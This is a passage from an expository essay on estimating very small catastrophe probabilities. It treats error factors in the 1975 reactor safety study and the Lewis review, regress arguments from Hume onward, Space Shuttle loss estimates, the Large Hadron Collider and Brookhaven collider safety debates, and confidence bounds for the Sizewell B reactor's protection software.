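| Melt after a medium pipe break, per reactor-year | 6×10⁻⁶ | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 40% |
| Two safety systems failing, per earthquake | 3×10⁻⁵ | 30 | 8.5 | 2.7×10⁻⁴ | 66% |

The earthquake figure that Rasmussen's team called the "log normal mean" is the median, because it lies halfway between two other values on a logarithmic scale. The mean is 8.5 times as high. Using means instead of medians also reduces the importance of small pipe breaks relative to medium ones, from more than three times to about one and a half times. Means are easier to combine, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts. Medians don't add up like this, and the team noted that some of their totals were slightly higher than the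 sum of the medians.

The mean is an odd number to report when the error factor F is very large. Once F exceeds about 220, the mean is above the 95th percentile, so the assessor is more than 95% sure that the true probability is below the mean.

The mean probability alone isn't enough to calculate the chance of at least one melt in a fleet of reactors. For a hundred reactors running for forty years, that chance is 18% if the probability is exactly 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and 41% if it is exactly 1.3×10⁻⁴, which is the mean for a median of 5×10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10. If all hundred reactors share the same unknown probability, with that median and error factor, the chance is 28%. This is lower than 41% because, as with the new valve, shared uncertainty makes multiple failures more likely to occur together for the same expected number of failures.

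### Repeating the doubt

Somebody had to estimate the error factor too. Suppose the assessor allows for this by multiplying the probability by a second uncertain factor, then a third, and so on. (The layers in the previous section multiplied a standard deviation. These multiply the failure probability itself.) If the factors are independent and lognormal, and each is as likely to be above 1 as below it, the median stays where it was and the squared spreads add up:

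mean = median × e^((σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)/2)

If the first error factor is 10 and its logarithm halves at each further layer of doubt, the error factors are 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 and so on. The squares of the logarithms add up to 4/3 of the first square, so even an endless series of doubts raises the mean only from 2.7 to 3.7 times the median. A single error factor of 14 would give the same result.

The result is very different when the errors stay the same size from layer to layer. With ten layers, each with an error factor of 10, the mean is 18,000 times the median, so a median of 5×10⁻⁵ gives a mean of 0.9 per reactor-year. An eleventh layer raises the mean to 2.4, which is impossible for a probability. The model already fails at ten layers, where 1.3% of the assessor's belief is on values greater than 1, and these impossible values contribute nearly 99% of the mean. Counting each of them as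 1 lowers the mean to 0.025.

A better model would apply the errors to the odds of a meltdown. Odds have no upper limit, so the probability would always stay below 1. The ten layers then give a mean probability of about 0.02. If equal layers are added without end, the mean rises slowly towards one half, and the assessor's belief becomes split between two possibilities: the reactor is almost certain to melt down within the year, or it will practically never do so.

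The mean stays finite only if the squares of the errors' logarithms have a finite sum. If the logarithms fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the mean settles at 5 times the median. If they fall as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/2 and so on, they still approach zero, but the mean grows without limit. These results assume that the layers are independent. If the logarithms halve at each layer (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on) but all the errors push in the same direction, the errors amount to a single error factor of 100, and the mean is 50 times the median.

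All of this assumes that each new factor has a median of 1. If each has a mean of 1 instead, the mean failure probability stays the same however many layers are added, but the median falls by a factor of 2.7 with each layer and is 18,000 times lower after ten. The added uncertainty then makes the reactor look safer in the typical case without changing the probability of a failure in the coming year.

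The effect of more doubt depends on whether the original number was a median or a mean. Rasmussen's team gave medians, so more doubt about their figures raises the estimate for the coming year.

### Hume's regress

David Hume thought layers of uncertainty would destroy any estimate. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argues that after judging how probable something is, a careful person should also allow for the chance of having judged badly. That allowance is also a judgement, so it needs its own correction, and so on without end. Each correction weakens the original belief, and Hume held that any finite quantity vanishes if it is reduced endlessly, so the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He didn't recommend living this way. He thought nature makes people go on believing despite the argument.

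As arithmetic, the argument leaves something out. Suppose somebody is 99% sure of a claim if their reasoning is sound, 99% sure that the reasoning is sound if a check on it was sound, and so on. Multiplying 0.99 by itself forever gives zero. But a claim may be true even though the reasoning for it was bad. If α is the probability of the claim when the reasoning is sound, β its probability when the reasoning is unsound, and q the probability that the reasoning is sound, then the probability of the claim is

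αq + β(1 − q) = β + (α − β)q

Let α be 0.99 and β be 0.5 at every level. With no doubt about the reasoning, the answer is 0.99. One level of doubt lowers it to 0.985, two levels to 0.983, and an endless series to 0.5/0.51, or about 0.980. Each level multiplies the influence of everything beyond it by 0.49, so distant levels hardly change the answer. Hume's result requires β to be zero at every level, which means that bad reasoning always leads to a false conclusion.

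The statistician Leonard Savage raised a different objection to probabilities of probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He pointed out that anyone who is unsure of a probability can average over its possible values and use the average as an ordinary probability. The second level then adds nothing, and once it is allowed, it is hard to see why there shouldn't be a third. Peijnenburg and Atkinson trace the worry about an endless hierarchy back to Hume in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011).

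They and others have since worked out when such a series has a definite value. *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (2010), a reply to their earlier work, objected that nobody had given a criterion for whether an infinite regress of this kind was consistent. In *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (2013), Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer the question for probabilities of probabilities. They define a regress whose terms form a convergent series and so determine a probability of infinite order, and they use a model built from machines that make coins to prove that the regress is consistent.

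An infinite regress can therefore be coherent and have a sensible answer. The proof doesn't establish that this is true of every regress, and the ten equal layers on the reactor show how one can fail. Savage's average is enough for a single reactor-year but not for a fleet over forty years, just as it wasn't enough for the two valves. For a regulator, the hard part is finding the size of the first few errors, which can't be derived from philosophy.

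### The Lewis review

In 1977, after long controversy over the study, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group included both critics and defenders of Rasmussen's work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method of event trees and fault trees and wanted the regulator to use it more. They couldn't tell whether 5×10⁻⁵ was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. They judged a factor of 5 too small but didn't have time to work out a replacement.

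Lewis and colleagues' most striking example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to stop the reaction. A single rod fails to do so about once in 10,000 demands. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 10⁻¹². If one rod failure in a hundred makes all the others fail too, the probability is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and again took the value halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." Halfway on an ordinary scale would have been 5×10⁻⁷, which is 500 times as high.

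The procedure looks even worse if one calculates the mean from the lognormal distribution. With the bounds as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is about 7×10⁻⁶, which is seven times the upper bound and nearly 7,000 times the figure the team used.

Lewis and colleagues preferred to base the estimate on records. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found the emergency shutdown system out of action, which was one such failure in 659 reactor-years. If the fault typically goes unnoticed for two weeks, the system is out of action about 6×10⁻⁵ of the time. This one incident therefore raised the estimate to four to five times the probability in the 1975 study, a change of nearly the whole stated margin.

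The team's margin of error didn't account for other weaknesses in the analysis. The team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump trip that, in one of the two reactors examined, cut the calculated risk from one type of accident by a factor of ten. The team also dropped some error margins partway through the calculation. On the other hand, the estimate may have been too high, because the team gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a serious cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975.

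The group disagreed about accidents nobody had thought of. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had found a new sequence of failures that would double or triple the total. This reassured some members, but others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a melt was well below the limit set by experience.

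Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. The NRC went further, announcing that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk, as quoted by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, consultants who drew on earlier reviews for the electricity industry agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13, but thought the mean was most likely 12 times too high and could be too low by a factor of less than 4. These corrections are compatible because widening the error bars raises the mean only if the median stays the same. If an estimate was both too confident and too pessimistic,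 correcting it may lower the mean.

If the median stays at 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, increasing the error factor from 5 to 10 raises the mean from 8×10⁻⁵ to 1.3×10⁻⁴, and increasing it to 30 raises the mean to 4.2×10⁻⁴. Lewis and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and they treated the difference between median and mean mostly as a matter of clear labelling. Yet anyone who accepted their criticism and kept the median should have raised the estimate for the coming year, even with no view on whether the median was too high or too low.

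### What limits the error factor

Years without an accident give the most direct limit on the probability of one. Rasmussen's team counted almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident that affected the public, and concluded that the probability was below 1 in 1,000. That limit is only twenty times their own estimate, but they did not use this evidence in calculating it.

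An assessor can include the operating record by multiplying the weight on each possible annual melt probability p by about e^(−np), the probability that reactors with that p run for n reactor-years without a melt. For example, an estimate with a median of 5×10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 30 has a mean of 4.2×10⁻⁴. After 2,000 reactor-years without a melt, the mean falls to 8×10⁻⁵, because the highest values had supplied most of the mean and the record reduces their weight the most.

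But Lewis and colleagues counted only about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors. Most of the rest came from the Navy, and they questioned the relevance of that experience. With 300 accident-free reactor-years, the mean falls only to 1.8×10⁻⁴. Whether submarine reactors are judged to resemble those in power stations therefore changes the result by a factor of more than two, about as much as any regress with quickly shrinking errors would.

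About fifteen years after Rasmussen's study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysed five plants, including two that his team had examined. Its *Perspectives and Uses*, which discusses the results, gives means and percentiles as well as medians. The 95th percentile for the probability of core damage was between 10 and 100 times the 5th, depending on the plant. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the error factors are between about 3 and 10, and the means are 1.3 to 2.7 times the medians.

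The analysts had also found a new type of failure, in the seals on the pumps that circulate cooling water. Including it raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. This finding justified the uncertainty of 1978, but the total still fell at one of the two plants from the 1975 study, partly because the owners had connected the safety systems of neighbouring reactors so that each could help the other. The NRC warned readers to treat any result below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year with caution, because the analysis might have missed something.

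The NRC's 1986 policy on safety goals calls for mean estimates, and the agency uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage. A reactor with a median estimate of 1 in 20,000 is at half the benchmark, but its mean exceeds the benchmark if the error factor is above 7, so whether it passes depends on the width of the error band.

### Core melts since 1975

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of cooling water as the largest contributor to melts in reactors of this type. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's study had been more useful for identifying how a reactor might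 melt than for estimating the exact probability.

Three Mile Island is still the only core melt at a large commercial reactor in the United States, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of 2×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, four times the 1975 median estimate. This is weak evidence against the estimate, because the chance of at least one melt in that time would have been 22% even if the estimate had been exactly right. Based on this record alone, the 90% interval for the rate is about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

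The worldwide record is longer but harder to interpret. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* points out that the 1975 figure implied a core melt every forty years on average for about 500 reactors. Power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of melts at 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year is one. Accidents have melted one core at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If these count as three events, the rate is 1.5×10⁻⁴, and the chance of three or more would have been 8% under the 1975 median. If they count as five, the rate is 2.5×10⁻⁴ and the chance of five or more is 0.4%, but that calculation treats the three Fukushima melts as independent, when a single tsunami disabled all three reactors.

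Both rates fall between the means for error factors of 10 and 30. We can conclude little from this, because Rasmussen's team was estimating the risk from American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a different core and no comparable containment building. Owners have also modified their plants and retrained staff since 1979, so the older accidents are weaker evidence about reactors running today. Fukushima is a bigger problem for the method, because the team had considered tidal waves at coastal plants and judged the risk negligible. They reasoned that designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, but the wave at Fukushima was much higher than its designers had allowed for.

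### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the Space Shuttle's failure probability differed so much that even a short flight record could show which were more accurate. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of Challenger, reported that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one in about 270 years.

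NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the chance of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses over those missions would be 39%, and at 1 in 100,000 per flight it would be about one in a million. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts estimated that the risk had fallen from roughly 1 in 10 on early flights to 1 in 90 on the last ones.

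An ordinary margin of error wouldn't have corrected the managers' figure. If 1 in 100,000 is the median, an error factor of 30 raises the mean to only about 1 in 12,000. Raising it to 1 in 68 would have required an error factor of more than 500, and nobody who believed the reasoning behind the estimate had grounds for one that large.

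## The Large Hadron Collider: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Bad reasoning, like that behind the shuttle managers' figure, matters even more when the estimate is far smaller and the feared accident would destroy the Earth. Both were true of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at very high energy.

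Critics mainly feared three disasters. A collision might produce a microscopic black hole that consumed the planet. It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, that turned every atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter. Or it might push empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

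The main reply is that the Earth and the Sun have survived far more high-energy collisions than the LHC will produce. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that more than 3×10²² of these impacts were at or above the LHC's collision energy, compared with about 10¹⁷ collisions planned for each of the two main detectors. By this estimate, cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 full LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun.

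The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because the LHC's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray strikes matter at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Such stars last a billion years or more, but black holes that could destroy the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed them much sooner.

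Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. However, Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that Mangano gave a talk in which he said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰.

### The formula for argument failure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of this kind gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. The probability of disaster itself has two parts:

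P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given". This is the formula that answered Hume, with a disaster in place of a belief.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe still happens is then almost exactly 10⁻⁹, and the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

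Nearly all of that total comes from the second part, so a smaller probability in the report would barely reduce the total. Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ is an extreme example. Even if the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each as low as one in a billion, their product would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, and the real disagreement is about the two numbers in its second part.

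### How often arguments contain flaws

Retraction rates give one indication of how often scientific papers are seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of 6 in 100,000 and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted, but they allow that physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones.

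People make mistakes in simple arithmetic more often than that. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, although a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think a risk analyst might make a mistake in one in a thousand simple calculations.

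Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. One safety argument for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to reach a limit of 2×10⁻⁹ per year on the chance of a catastrophe. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the limit.

These rates measure different things, and it matters which one goes into the formula. If every slip counts as a flaw, P(flawed) may be 10%, but the chance of disaster given a flaw is tiny, because most rounding errors don't affect a paper's conclusion. If only errors that would overturn the conclusion count, P(flawed) is much smaller and the chance of disaster given a flaw is larger. Johnson uses the 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 rates to suggest a ceiling on the LHC's risk. That is legitimate, because the chance of disaster given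 a flaw can't exceed 1, but the ceiling is a poor guide to the mean failure probability.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. This was a failure of theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb knew the relevant theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons from a bomb that yielded 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

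The chance that an argument is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

if calculation errors are independent of the other two. With made-up values of 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the product is 97.9%, leaving a 2.1% chance of a flaw. The division is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A second team can catch a units error by repeating the sum, but repeating Kelvin's sum would only have confirmed his answer.

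Part of the theory behind the safety argument on black holes has already failed. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind this assurance, and in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 review then relied on Hawking radiation, which physicists expect to make small black holes evaporate. After a leading theorist questioned that process in 2004, CERN commissioned the work on dense stars.

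Johnson suspects that the physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached, and quotes the CERN theorist John Ellis calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". But a conclusion can be true even if several arguments for it were bad. The history is good evidence that P(flawed) isn't negligible, but only weak evidence about the chance of disaster when an argument fails.

### The Brookhaven estimates

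The 30-step argument concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, which collides gold nuclei. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) reasoned that cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space, and that if these collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside new stars and blow them up. The observed number of exploding stars therefore limits how often such collisions can make dangerous strangelets. From their limit of 2×10⁻⁹ per year, they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

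Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that this doesn't follow. At 2×10⁻⁹ per year, the expected number of disasters in 500 million years is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

Brookhaven's director asked Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists for a safety report on the laboratory's collider, RHIC. They based their argument on the Moon, which has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays have been striking its surface directly for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. In their first version, they calculated on cautious assumptions that the risk was at most 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they tightened the weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, withdrew the reassurance and declined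 to say what risk would be acceptable.

For a population of six billion, a risk of 1 in 100,000 means 60,000 expected deaths. The limit from exploding stars, 2×10⁻⁸ over ten years, means 120. Kent stresses that these are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. But he doubts that anyone would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

Even the limit of 1 in 100,000 was weaker than it looked. As Kent explained in a note added in 2015, the physicists obtained it by assuming a strangelet rate at which the Moon should have met one fatal strangelet so far. At that rate, the Moon would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against the rate. A rate can be excluded with 95% confidence only if the Moon should have met three fatal strangelets by now, which makes the limit three times as high. In the same note, Kent corrected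 his own mistake of doubling the weakest limit in the published article, a figure Johnson had queried.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already looked for ways both limits could fail. The lunar limit assumes that collisions between iron nuclei are a fair substitute for collisions between gold nuclei, so it fails if only gold collisions can produce strangelets. The stellar limit fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before a star can form around them. Kent argued that establishing a limit of one in a billion requires about that much confidence in every assumption behind it. In their revised report, Jaffe and colleagues had already written that they didn't consider the limits central to the case for safety, because basic physics ruled out the danger.

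Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different weakness. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common, all surviving observers would find that their own planet had escaped, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at other planets and old stars. That doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and give no warning.

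For vacuum decay, they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such disasters happen at most once in a billion years, and that colliders add at most a thousandth of that rate, or 10⁻¹² per year.

Ord and colleagues present this as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. They say the flaw went unnoticed for the collider's first five years and was then fixed. The fix had problems too. Kent points out in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that a strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If disasters strike at a constant rate from then on, we cannot infer that rate from the planet's formation date. The inference may still work for vacuum decay, which would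 ruin a region of space whether or not it contained planets. But the 10⁻¹² figure also relies on the factor of a thousand, and the Brookhaven physicists' analysis supports only a factor of ten under the most cautious assumptions.

These errors make it hard to believe that an argument of this type has only a one in a million chance of containing a mistake. But we can't use them to estimate how often such arguments are flawed, since critics examined the Brookhaven arguments because they looked doubtful.

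### A limit of 1,000 expected deaths

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable loss. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider's whole operation. Among 6.5 billion people, that allows a probability of disaster of at most 1,000/(6.5×10⁹), or 1.5×10⁻⁷. The first part of the formula can't be negative, so

P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed) ≤ 1.5×10⁻⁷

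If only one safety argument of this kind in 10,000 contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. "Probing the Improbable" considers it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concludes that the 2008 safety report shouldn't have been the last word.

The table gives the expected deaths from the second part alone.

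| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 arguments flawed | 1 in 1,000 flawed | 1 in 10,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 650,000 | 65,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 65,000 | 6,500 | 650 |
| 1 in a million | 65 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.065 | 0.0065 | 0.00065 |

In their first example, Ord and colleagues set the chance of disaster given a flawed argument at 1 in 1,000. If one argument in 10,000 is flawed, that gives 650 expected deaths, and the LHC passes. The flaw rates narrow the choice of column, but the results differ far more between rows, and nobody has data for choosing a row. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster given a flaw.

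If the safety report turned out to contain a serious but unidentified error, a dangerous black hole would still need extra dimensions to form. It would also have to be stable, which conflicts with basic quantum theory, and then grow quickly. Jaffe and colleagues list four separate conditions for a strangelet disaster and consider each of them unlikely. A mistake about white dwarfs would leave most of these obstacles in place, so a value well below 0.15% is defensible. But this defence relies on a judgement about physics at untested energies, which is the kind of judgement the formula is meant to put in doubt. The judgement should at least be written down. Instead, according to Johnson, CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that officials had instructions to call the probability zero.

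The limit of 1,000 deaths is also generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten for the Brookhaven collider, which would lower the allowed probability a hundredfold. He also scaled up British rules for radioactive waste and arrived at a probability limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

### Can doubt lower the estimate?

A flaw in an argument could mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims. Rearranging the formula shows when doubt raises the estimate:

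P(disaster) − P(disaster | sound) = P(flawed) × [P(disaster | flawed) − P(disaster | sound)]

Allowing for a flawed argument raises the estimate whenever disaster is more likely if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. Ord and colleagues argue that when the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. This is convincing for figures that small, but it wouldn't be enough for Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, which some reviewers thought twelve times too high. It is also weaker when the reported figure is a deliberately pessimistic upper limit, like those for Brookhaven, because the true risk may be far below the limit even if the argument contains an error.

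Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, and any chance of losing billions of lives seems to outweigh the reason for dropping it. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

For the collider they don't cancel as completely, because physicists had described ways in which running it might cause a disaster, and nobody had described a comparable danger in leaving it off. But anyone who counts very improbable harms also has to count very improbable benefits, such as Kent's suggestion that a discovery might one day save a great many lives. He allowed that the probability of this, though perhaps small, needn't be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵.

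The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. They accept this and work out the consequence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that readers should take a report's one in a billion at face value. The estimate becomes

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The calculation doubts the method but keeps its inputs. If the method is right and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the estimate falls to 2×10⁻⁹, only twice the report's figure. The choice of that one input therefore matters more than 90% doubt about the whole approach.

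### Independent arguments and shared errors

A second safety argument helps if it would still hold when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano give three such arguments. Several lines of theory imply that tiny black holes decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, with no visible harm. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would rule out the dangerous kinds.

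Suppose each of three arguments has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments fail is one in a million. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a single mistake that would ruin all three, and that the rest of each argument's 1% is independent. The chance that all three fail is then just over 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Adding more arguments open to the same mistake would barely reduce it. The three control rods in the Lewis review are a physical example of the same problem.

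The gain is even smaller if the chance of disaster rises as more arguments fail. One wrong argument may mean only that somebody made a mistake, but if three unrelated arguments all turned out to be wrong, physicists would have to suspect that they had misunderstood something basic.

Kent warned that the theoretical case and the astronomical limits for Brookhaven are not independent, because the limits also rely on theory. For black holes, however, a shared principle helps the safety case. A stable black hole could lose its charge only through a quantum process much like the one that makes black holes decay. If physicists are wrong about the principle behind both processes, the argument that black holes decay fails, but the black holes also stay charged, which strengthens the astronomical argument.

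Reviewers can also share errors. CERN's 2008 safety review had five authors, four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. (Johnson says all five did, but the title page places Igor Tkachev at an institute in Moscow.) In 2007 one of the LHC's magnets burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing it, the chance of all four missing it would be 1 in 10,000. It is much more likely that the reviewers looked at the design in the same way.

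Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other. Kent took the second role in his 2000 paper and found gaps that the original assessors had missed or neglected. The second team reduces the risk of a shared error only if it is free to question the first team's assumptions.

The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009, and CERN switched it off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade, with a restart due in 2030. No catastrophe occurred, which was to be expected whether the probability of one was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴⁰. Tegmark and Bostrom would add that nobody could have survived a catastrophe to record it.

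## The Sizewell B reactor software: the worst case consistent with limited confidence

In the collider dispute, nobody had data on the chance of disaster if the safety argument was wrong. British nuclear engineers faced a smaller version of this problem around 1990, when they had to decide how far to trust the Sizewell B reactor's software. Unlike the physicists, they could run tests. Their difficulties later prompted a method for combining limited confidence with the results of a limited number of tests.

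Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk with two separate protection systems. A minister told the British Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The primary system has four redundant channels, but all four run identical copies of the software and so share its design errors.

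The original safety case required the primary system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, recounts that in 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate thought software could meet about that figure if it passed a demanding set of checks. The inspectorate didn't think anyone could demonstrate a rate of one failure in 100,000 demands. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister's assurance that the software would not run the primary system until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

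In January 1993 the British Computer Society told the inspectorate that it was "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the reactor's overall safety case did not need the software to be perfect (Wilkie, 1993, *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*). In October the inspectorate was still assessing the case (Hansard, 1993).

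The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ was sufficient, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim (10⁻⁴, according to Littlewood and colleagues). The regulators accepted the new figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the code. After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran many simulated demands, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

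Some experts had wanted those tests before the decision, to gain more confidence in the 10⁻³ figure rather than to support a lower one. The study group found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time was roughly that if we are fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, we can claim only 10⁻³ and treat it as the true value. In their 2011 paper, they work out when that step is justified.

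### The bound without tests

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability per demand is no higher than y, and isn't willing to say anything more. Many different spreads of belief fit this statement. To find the one with the highest mean failure probability, move all the belief as far up as the statement allows. The part below y, with weight 1 − x, moves to y itself. The rest, with weight x, moves to 1, which means a system that fails every time. The mean is then

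y(1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

This is the formula for argument failure with the chance of disaster given a flaw set to 1. Bishop and colleagues assume this worst case so that they don't have to guess the chance, as Ord and colleagues had to.

To claim 10⁻³ on the basis of confidence in 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs x + 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁴x to be at most 10⁻³. This gives

x ≤ (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴)/(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0009

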